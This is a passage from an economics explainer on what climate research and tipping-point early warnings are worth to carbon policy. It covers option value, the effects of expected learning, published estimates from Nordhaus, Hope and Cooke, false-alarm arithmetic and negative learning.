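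In the main case, the possible losses are 2.26, 5 and 7.74 percent. The same method gives an SCC of $189 per tC before a study and $129, $183 or $255 after it, depending on which loss the study finds. Replacing the three possible losses with the middle one would lower the SCC by about $6, but learning that the loss is 2.26 percent would lower it by about $60, and learning that it is 7.74 percent would raise it by about $66.

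The risk premium is 17 times as large in the fast case as in the main case, but the value of research is 40 times as large. With the cost of cuts from the worked example, learning J would be worth about $10 billion a year in the main case and $400 billion a year in the fast one. The dollar amounts depend on that invented cost, but their ratio does not, as long as enough emissions remain to be cut.

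### What the prospect of learning does to today's price

So far we have assumed that the study comes before the decision. Usually, though, a government has to act now and expects to know more later, so it must choose whether to cut emissions more in the meantime or wait.

Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, and Claude Henry, in the same year, gave an influential answer by considering irreversible choices, such as damming a valley. Mäler and Fisher, in *Environment, Uncertainty, and Option Values*, present the argument as a decision over two periods. To illustrate, suppose a dam would earn $10 million in the first period and $50 million in the second. The untouched valley would earn nothing in the first period, and in the second it would be worth either $100 million or nothing, with even odds.

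If nobody will learn more before the second period, keeping the valley is worth $50 million on average and the dam is worth $60 million, so the planner builds the dam. Now suppose the planner will learn the valley's value at the start of the second period. A planner who waits can keep the valley if it is worth $100 million and build the dam if the valley is worth nothing. Waiting is then worth an average of ½ × 100 + ½ × 50 = $75 million, which is more than the $60 million from building now.

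The prospect of information thus favors the choice that keeps options open, which economists call the irreversibility effect. It arises even without risk aversion, since the planner here considers only averages. The added value of waiting, $25 million in this example, is the quasi-option value, which the OECD describes as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. The value of information for the whole decision is only $15 million, because a planner who expected no information would have built the dam and earned $60 million. Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, showed that the two values are distinct but one bounds the other, and that some of these conclusions change when the planner can develop part of the land.

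Emissions are like the dam in that a ton stays in the air for a long time and may start a collapse. This similarity suggests that the prospect of better science should raise today's carbon price. But emissions differ from the dam in that a later government can make up for today's emissions by cutting its own. If it knows the damage, it will cut most when the damage is severe.

A two-period example shows both forces. The world emits 10 billion tons today and will emit another 10 billion later unless it cuts, at the same cost as before. The harm from each ton rises with total emissions, by $2 for each billion tons if the damage is mild and by $10 if it is severe. The two cases are equally likely, and there is no risk aversion. If the later government doesn't learn which case holds, it acts on the average of $6. It cuts 7.5 billion tons, and the expected harm from one of today's tons is $75.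 If it learns first, it cuts 3.3 billion tons in the mild case and all 10 billion in the severe one. The harm from one of today's tons is then $33 or $100, or $67 on average. Expecting to learn therefore lowers today's carbon price.

The table adds a case in which severe damage rises by $30 for each billion tons. It shows the expected harm from a ton emitted today, which today's price should equal.

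| Rise in harm per billion tons | Later government learns nothing | Later government learns first |
|---|---|---|
| $2 or $10 | $75 | $67 |
| $2 or $30 | $160 | $167 |
| $2 or $30, and it can also remove carbon from the air | $123 | $92 |

In the second row, the later government stops all emissions even if it learns nothing. In the severe case it would also like to remove some of today's tons but cannot, so learning leads to no further cuts. In the mild case, learning lets it emit more, which makes today's tons more harmful. In this row, then, expecting to learn raises the price. If the government could also remove carbon at the same rising cost, as in the third row, it could undo today's emissions, and expecting to learn would lower the price again.

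*Decision Making and the Temporal Resolution of Uncertainty* (Epstein, 1980) gives the general condition for whether the prospect of learning increases or reduces early action. The condition concerns the curve that relates the benefit of acting today to what people will believe later. Better information pushes the probabilities people will later assign toward zero or one. If the curve bends upward, these more extreme beliefs raise its average, so the prospect of learning increases early action; if it bends downward, the prospect of learning reduces early action. If the curve does neither throughout, the effect depends on what people will learn. In the example, the curve bends downward until the later government runs out of emissions to cut, and has an upward kink at that point.

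Epstein also showed that the effect can depend on preferences. Expecting to learn more about the return on savings gives a person a reason to save more today, because the information makes savings more useful, and a reason to spend more today, because it makes the future look better. With standard preferences, the reason to save is stronger if γ is below 1 and the reason to spend is stronger if γ is above 1. They cancel at γ = 1.

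Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, found the same threshold in a model closer to climate change. People consume a good that may prove toxic, and the harm depends on how much of it has built up over two periods. Better information before the second period makes people richer on average, so they have less reason to hold back now. It also makes their later consumption vary more, because they will adjust to what they learn, and cautious people prepare for that by consuming less now. With constant γ, the prospect of better information reduces early consumption only if γ is below 1. In one simulation with γ = 0.5, early consumption falls from 10 to 4 as the information improves, and to below 2 if people also cannot remove any of the toxic stock. With γ = 2, better information increases early consumption, unless the stock is irreversible, when it can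 either raise or lower it.

Most estimates of γ are above 1, so in this model expecting better climate science usually justifies more emissions today. Gollier and colleagues note that many climate models of the 1990s used a γ of 1, which may explain why studies using those models found that learning had little effect on policy.

Cutting emissions also has irreversible costs, since a government cannot recover the money it spends on equipment if the damage turns out to be mild. Charles Kolstad showed in 1996 that this can make early precaution a mistake. In 1997 Alistair and David Ulph found that the prospect of learning can justify higher emissions now, even in what Gollier and colleagues call a textbook model of global warming. However, *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* concludes that the irreversibility effect holds more widely than economists generally recognize. It fails when the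 elasticity of intertemporal substitution ψ is low, and holds if information is more valuable when people keep more flexibility.

This last result matters for DSICE, where γ is 10 and ψ is 1.5. Under standard preferences, a γ below 1 always comes with a ψ above 1, so Gollier and colleagues' model cannot show which of the two produces the result. If ψ does, the result could still hold in DSICE despite the high γ. Epstein's explanation also suggests that ψ is responsible, because it depends on how easily people shift consumption between dates, which ψ measures. But he too used standard preferences, and he left the alternatives to later research.

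Epstein's paper contains the most direct objection to using a smaller variance as a stand-in for research. He compared people who learn earlier how a given uncertainty resolves with people who start out less uncertain. Both changes make risk-averse people better off, but Epstein found no general relationship between their effects on behavior. In one of his examples, a firm orders its machines before it hires workers, and it learns the selling price of its product in between. Starting out with a narrower range of possible prices changes the order for machines in the same direction as learning the price later would. DSICE runs with a smaller q describe people who start out less uncertain, so they cannot show whether the prospect of research should raise or lower today's carbon price, or by how much.

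### Paying for news that nobody can use

In DSICE's main case, where γ is above 1/ψ, people with Epstein–Zin preferences also value early news that changes no decision. Epstein, Farhi and Strzalecki (2014), in *How Much Would You Pay to Resolve Long-Run Risk?*, asked what share of consumption, now and in every later year, such people would give up to have all uncertainty about their future consumption resolved in the next period, if they could not use the knowledge to change their consumption. The share depends on their preferences and on how consumption grows.

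| Consumption growth | γ | ψ | Share given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run growth risk, as in Bansal and Yaron | 7.5 | 1.5 | 23 to 24% |
| Long-run growth risk, as in Bansal and Yaron | 10 | 1.5 | 29 to 31% |
| Independent from month to month | 10 | 1.5 | 9.5% |
| Independent from month to month | 2 | 1.5 | 1.2% |
| Independent from month to month | 2 | 0.2 | −0.9% |
| Rare disasters with a constant probability | 4 | 2 | 18% |
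| Rare disasters with a changing probability | 3 | 1 | 42% |

People would pay most for news about shocks that last, because these shocks affect consumption for many years. With long-run growth risk, they would give up 48 to 57 percent of their consumption to eliminate the risk altogether, and about half as much for the news.

Epstein and colleagues consider it implausible that anyone would give up a quarter of lifetime consumption just to know earlier. They acknowledge that this is a subjective judgment, and they know of no market or experimental evidence on how strong the preference for knowing earlier is. Some evidence suggests that people can even prefer not to know early. Many choose not to learn the results of tests for serious diseases, although the results would help them plan.

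Their results table also contains small negative values. When γ is below 1/ψ, people would pay to avoid early news, so a model with γ = 2 and ψ = 0.2 could give a study a negative value if the study's findings had little effect on policy.

The high payments come from the same parameters that make the spread of J important in DSICE. Suppose tipping is certain, nobody can prevent it, and in 50 years it is equally likely to reduce consumption by 20 percent or leave it unchanged. With γ = 10, ψ = 1.5, a weight β of 0.985 on the next year and otherwise constant consumption, Epstein–Zin welfare implies that society would give up 1.1 percent of its consumption forever to learn today which outcome will occur. In an economy that consumes $100 trillion a year, this is more than $1 trillion a year, about 15 times the $75 billion in the worked example. If tipping were possible but not certain, society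 would pay less, but still something. With standard preferences, it would pay nothing.

An economist who used DSICE to value a study would therefore get the gain from cutting emissions by a better amount plus the value placed on early news for its own sake. Comparing welfare with and without the study would not separate the two, and the second could easily be larger.

A third run of the model could separate the value of early news from the value of the study for policy. In this run the planner learns the study's result but has to keep the emission cuts and savings that would have been best without it. The gain over a run without the study is the value of early news. The further gain when the planner is free to respond is the value for policy. A government that does not want to spend public money just to give its citizens news sooner would count only the value for policy.

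## Calculated values of climate information and early warning

Economists have been estimating the value of better climate knowledge since the 1990s. Their estimates range from about $1 billion to more than $500 billion for each year that the knowledge comes sooner, depending on what people learn, how strongly the economist discounts the future, and what governments would have done without that knowledge.

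### Learning about damages

Nordhaus and Popp (1997), in *What is the Value of Scientific Knowledge?*, used PRICE, a probabilistic version of Nordhaus's earlier models, to value knowledge of all the uncertain quantities together and of each one alone. Learning everything sooner is worth $1 billion to $2 billion for each year gained. Knowing the damage from warming and the cost of cutting emissions would provide 75 percent of the value, and everything else, including the physics of the climate, would provide the rest. This fits the theory of the value of information, because damage determines the right carbon price and the cost of cuts determines how much emitters respond to it.

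*The value of information for integrated assessment models of climate change* (Newbold and Marten, 2014) separately estimates the value of learning about damage at low temperatures, damage at high temperatures, and the climate's sensitivity to carbon. It measures this value as the largest fixed share of consumption that a planner would pay for a new study before setting a carbon tax. In the central results, a study of damage at high temperatures is worth the most. Such evidence is also the scarcest, because most empirical studies of damage stop at about three degrees of warming. This is the published result closest to the post-tipping damage level J, but it concerns losses that grow with warming, not a permanent loss after a collapse.

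*Optimal Climate Policy When Damages Are Unknown* (Rudik, 2020) estimates that learning about the damage function over time is worth $750 billion, a little under 1 percent of one year's world output. The planner in the model learns from the damage that gradual warming causes, so the figure does not include the value of learning about damage after a tipping point.

### Learning how fast the planet warms

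The largest estimates concern knowledge of the climate itself. Chris Hope of the University of Cambridge valued better knowledge of the transient climate response, which is the warming after the CO2 concentration has risen by 1 percent a year for 70 years, long enough to double. Halving the traditional range of 1 to 2.8 degrees would be worth $10.3 trillion if the result came in time to adjust emissions in 2020, and $9.7 trillion if it came in time for 2030, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *The value of climate change research* (2015). Hope adds that the world gains the $10 trillion only if governments use the result to reset emissions to the best level.

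Hope did not say which study would halve the range. Cooke, Golub and colleagues (2016), in *Using the social cost of carbon to value earth observing systems*, started from a particular instrument instead: CLARREO, a proposed satellite mission that would measure the planet's temperature trend more accurately than existing weather satellites. Natural ups and downs, drift in the instruments and gaps in the orbit all blur the trend. Its variance after Δt years of observation is

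σ² = (12/Δt³) × (σ²ᵥ τᵥ + σ²_c τ_c + σ²ₒ τₒ)

The three terms stand for natural variability, calibration and orbit. Each is a variance multiplied by the number of years over which errors of that kind persist. A better instrument reduces the calibration term but not the natural variability term.

According to the figures Cooke and colleagues use for cloud measurements, a trend that a perfect instrument would establish in 20 years takes 25 years with CLARREO's accuracy and 66 years with existing accuracy.

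In the temperature study, the world emits as usual until the satellites show, with 95 percent confidence, that the planet is warming by more than 0.2 degrees per decade. It then switches to whichever of three lower emissions paths has the highest expected net benefit. If doubling CO2 would eventually warm the planet by between 3.4 and 4.7 degrees, CLARREO would trigger the switch in 2040. The existing satellites would trigger it by 2040 only if that warming were above 8.5 degrees.

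The better satellite system is worth $16.7 trillion at a discount rate of 2.5 percent, $9 trillion at 3 percent and $1.07 trillion at 5 percent. But a world that always switches to the strictest path is $1.2 trillion worse off with the better system at 5 percent, because it starts paying for overly expensive cuts sooner.

Cooke, Golub and colleagues (2016), in *Real Option Value for New Measurements of Cloud Radiative Forcing*, repeated the calculation for the sunlight that clouds reflect. The response of low clouds to warming is the main reason the climate's sensitivity is uncertain. For this measurement, the better system is worth $38.8, $19.9 and $2.0 trillion at the same three discount rates, roughly double the earlier values. The existing instruments would take longer to detect a change in clouds than a change in temperature, so the new ones save more time.

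### Why the totals differ

The totals are hard to compare, but four of these studies also show the cost of a delay. The table gives the Cooke figures at a discount rate of 3 percent. For the temperature trend, it uses the 2013 version of the study, which counts avoided damage but not the cost of emissions cuts.

| Study | What people learn | Total value | Value of one year sooner |
|---|---|---|---|
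| Nordhaus and Popp | All uncertain quantities | not comparable | $1 to 2 billion |
| Hope | Transient climate response, half the range | $10.3 trillion | $60 billion |
| Cooke and colleagues, temperature | Warming trend | $11.7 trillion | $250 billion |
| Cooke and colleagues, clouds | Change in reflected sunlight | $19.9 trillion | $580 billion |

The gap between the top and bottom rows arises largely because the studies assume different policies before new information arrives. In the satellite studies, governments do nothing about emissions until the evidence passes the threshold. Information therefore moves them from having no policy to having a good one, and its value includes most of the cost of having had no policy. In a model like Nordhaus's, the planner already cuts emissions on the basis of average estimates, and new information only corrects the size of the cuts.

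The value of the satellites in the cloud study depends on this assumption. If society insists on 95 percent confidence before it acts, instead of 90 percent, their value rises from $17.2 to $19.9 trillion, because the stricter standard delays action more under the existing system than under the new one. Cooke and colleagues acknowledge this dependence and compare their decision rule to a thought experiment. A government that moved to a moderate path straight away would get much of the benefit without launching any satellites. The estimates are therefore a fair measure of what the satellites are worth if society waits for this level of confidence before acting.

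The discount rate explains much of the remaining difference. Raising it from 2.5 to 5 percent divides the value of the temperature measurements by 16, a far larger effect than any change in the launch date or the required confidence.

Jin, Hoagland and Buesseler (2020) estimate that a 20-year research programme on how much carbon marine life carries into the deep sea is worth about $0.5 trillion. They note that this estimate depends on the accuracy of the predictions, the shape of the damage function and people's initial uncertainty.

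### Learning about thresholds

None of these estimates includes an irreversible tipping point whose damage is unknown. *Uncertain climate thresholds and optimal economic growth* (Keller, Bolker and Bradford, 2004) comes closer by adding a possible collapse of the Atlantic circulation to a model of economic growth, with uncertainty about both the CO2 level that would trigger it and the damage it would cause. In this model, large emission cuts could be worthwhile to avoid or delay even a small loss, including when the planner expects to learn more later.

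But they also found that the uncertainty itself can reduce the best near-term emissions cuts, whereas in DSICE a wider spread of damage raises the carbon price. In their model the trigger is fixed but unknown, so a planner may decide that staying below its lowest possible level costs too much. In DSICE, every bit of warming adds to the hazard, so cutting a little more always has some benefit.

In 2012, Alexander Lorenz and colleagues asked when the prospect of learning about a threshold should change emissions today. They confirmed an earlier result that learning about gradual damage or the climate's sensitivity raises welfare considerably, but that expecting to learn hardly changes what governments should do beforehand. With an irreversible threshold, expecting to learn can change this a great deal, though only if the information arrives within a narrow window of time. If it arrives long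 before the world nears the threshold, a later government can react in time, and if it arrives after the crossing, it is useless. In between, cutting emissions now keeps open the possibility of acting on the information.

The value of reducing uncertainty also depends on the planner's decision rule. McInerney, Lempert and Keller (2012), in *What are robust strategies in the face of uncertain climate threshold responses?*, compared a planner who maximizes average welfare with planners who give extra weight to the worst cases. Reducing uncertainty is worth more to the cautious planners.

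*Early detection of changes in the North Atlantic meridional overturning circulation*, by Keller, Deutsch and colleagues, found that measuring the Atlantic current about once a decade could well fail to detect a change until too late, because the measurements are too infrequent and imprecise. A confident early prediction could be worth orders of magnitude more than an ocean observation system usually costs, but it was still unclear whether any feasible system could deliver one.

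None of these studies puts a separate price on knowing J. Keller, Bolker and Bradford treat the damage as uncertain, but they report how this changes emission cuts, not what a planner would pay to know the damage. Newbold and Marten price knowledge of damage but do not model a collapse. The only figures for J are the rough ones from the worked example, about $10 billion a year in DSICE's main case and $400 billion a year in its fast case. Both rest on an invented cost of cutting emissions. The lower figure is not far from Nordhaus and Popp's, though theirs is in dollars from a time when the world economy was much smaller.

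### How good a warning can be

An early warning concerns whether and when a system will tip, and the usual method needs no model of the damage. A system close to a tipping point recovers more slowly from small disturbances. If 55 percent of a disturbance is left after a year, and decades later 61 percent of a new one is left after the same time, the forces that hold the system in place have weakened. Scientists estimate the fraction left after a year, φ, from a long record of measurements. The rate of recovery is α = −ln φ, and it falls to zero at the tipping point.

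Estimating a tipping date requires extrapolating the trend, and the result depends on the kind of tipping. Suppose α fell from 0.6 to 0.5 a year over 30 years, which matches the fractions above. In the most commonly assumed kind, the present state ceases to exist at the tipping point. Under steadily growing pressure, the square of α falls linearly and would reach zero after another 68 years. In another kind, the system begins to swing more and more widely at the tipping point. There, α itself falls linearly and would reach zero after another 150 years.

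*From trends to optimized forecasts* (Du Plessis, Volodina and colleagues, 2026) lists the conditions for the method to work: slowly changing pressure, small and simple random noise, enough good data, and a system already near its tipping point. Often nobody can check whether these conditions hold. Combining records from different instruments can by itself change the estimate of α. Deep-learning models sometimes detect danger earlier but still raise false alarms, especially in situations unlike those in their training data.

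Du Plessis and colleagues argue that a forecast needs a time limit, because nobody can refute a prediction that a system will tip some day. With a limit, scientists can count how often a method catches real tipping events and how often it raises false alarms. They have to do this mostly in simulations, which must include systems that do not tip so that scientists can measure the false alarm rate.

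The difference is large when tipping is unlikely. Suppose the chance of tipping within the time limit is 5 percent, and a method detects 80 percent of real events but also gives a warning in 20 percent of cases without tipping. Of 1,000 cases, 50 tip, and the method warns of 40 of them. It also gives 190 false warnings. A warning therefore raises the chance of tipping from 5 percent to only 17 percent.

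Such a weak signal can still be useful, depending on what the response costs. Suppose tipping would cause $10 trillion in damage, and a response that starts in time prevents all of it. The table shows what the warning system is then worth to a government that considers only average outcomes.

| Cost of the response | Best policy without warnings | Best policy with warnings | Value of the warnings |
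|---|---|---|---|
| $0.1 trillion | Respond anyway | Respond anyway | nothing |
| $0.5 trillion | Either choice costs the same | Respond if warned | $285 billion |
| $1 trillion | Do nothing | Respond if warned | $170 billion |
| $2 trillion | Do nothing | Do nothing | nothing |

Du Plessis and colleagues likewise argue that if a response costs nothing, people should carry it out with or without a warning, so the warning adds nothing. A warning that is right one time in six cannot justify a very expensive response.

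### Whether a warning comes in time

The table assumes that the response starts early enough. Governments need time to decide, and their measures need time to take effect, before tipping starts. If this takes 25 years in total, a warning 20 years ahead comes too late to prevent the collapse by cutting emissions. For the Atlantic circulation, Du Plessis and colleagues give a horizon of 20 to 50 years as an example. A system can sometimes cross its threshold without tipping if the pressure falls again quickly, which gives governments a little more time.

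A late warning may still help people prepare. An ice sheet takes centuries to melt, so coastal cities could build defences or move, and the loss J would be smaller than if sea-level rise took them by surprise. Economists have studied this use of information since at least 1991, when Yohe applied it to the protection of coastal property in *Uncertainty, Climate Change and the Economic Value of Information*. In DSICE, however, the distribution of J is fixed, and preparing cannot reduce the damage.

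Warnings also have effects that a single-planner model leaves out. News of a coming collapse could upset financial markets long before any physical damage, so part of the loss would arrive early. On the other hand, Du Plessis and colleagues cite evidence that countries cooperate less when they are less sure where a threshold lies. Locating the threshold more precisely could make an agreement easier to reach, which would be worth more than fine-tuning a carbon price that everyone already pays.

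A warning does not change the spread of J. A trend in the recovery rate cannot show how long the change will take or what the new state will be like, both of which Du Plessis and colleagues consider vital for weighing a response. An early-warning system and a study of damage are therefore complements. The warning system improves the estimate of the hazard, and the damage study determines how large a hazard must be before it is worth paying to avoid.

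### What the research costs

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder, is spending £81 million (a little over $100 million) over five years on Forecasting Tipping Points, a programme to build an early-warning system. The programme concentrates on the Greenland ice sheet and the subpolar gyre, a circulating current in the North Atlantic. Resources' *Investing in Information to Respond to a Changing Climate* assumes that a single observation system costs about $500 million, and Scientia (2018) puts the world's spending on climate observation at $4 billion a year.

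A programme of ARIA's size can pay for itself even if its chance of success is small. If knowing something a year sooner is worth $10 billion to the world, a 1 percent chance of doing so covers the cost. At Nordhaus and Popp's lower figure of $1 billion, the chance has to be about 10 percent. It has to be much higher if a government counts only its own country's benefits. Britain produces about 3 percent of world output, and if it gets the same share of the benefit, the required chance at $10 billion is about one in three. At $1 billion, the programme would have to bring the knowledge forward by more than three years to cover its cost.

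The Met Office, Britain's national weather service, used a calculation of this kind in its business case for a £97 million supercomputer. The case included a study in which Hope valued better information about the climate's sensitivity at about $590 billion worldwide. The computer would only raise the chance of getting that information sooner, and Britain would receive only part of the gain. Cambridge Network's *Cambridge academic helps to improve climate modelling* reports the resulting benefit to Britain as just under £1 billion, which is about a quarter of 1 percent of the worldwide figure and ten times the price of the computer.

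### When research misleads

These calculations assume that a study moves beliefs toward the truth, or at least that its stated reliability is accurate. In 2008 Michael Oppenheimer, Brian O'Neill and Mort Webster described cases of what they called negative learning, in which new information moved scientists away from what later proved to be the right answer. In the early 1980s, for example, improved chemistry in the models lowered the predicted loss of ozone to a few percent. In 1985 scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, caused by reactions that the models had left out. Similarly, a rapid collapse of the West Antarctic ice sheet came to seem less likely before satellites showed parts of it speeding up.

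Negative learning can leave people confident and wrong, which makes it more dangerous than an honest widening of the range, which can improve decisions. In 2013, for example, the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change lowered the bottom of its likely range for the warming from doubled CO2 from 2 to 1.5 degrees and withdrew its best estimate of 3 degrees. Mild warming had become more plausible, but scientists had also found that they knew less than they thought, and for a cautious society that can be bad news on balance. By 2021, as Cai notes, the best estimate was back at 3 degrees and the range had narrowed to 2.5 to 4.

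In the worked example with carbon prices of $60 and $140, a risk-neutral government that does not know whether damage is mild or severe sets a price of $100 and loses $80 billion a year either way. If a study wrongly convinces it that severe damage is mild, it sets a price of $60, emitters cut eight billion tons too little, and the loss is $320 billion a year. Mistaking mild damage for severe causes the same loss. A correct study saves $80 billion a year and a wrong one adds $240 billion, so a government that treats the finding as certain gains on average only if the study is right more than three times out of four. At exactly three out of four, the study is worth nothing to that government, but it would be worth $20 billion a year to one that allowed for the chance of error.
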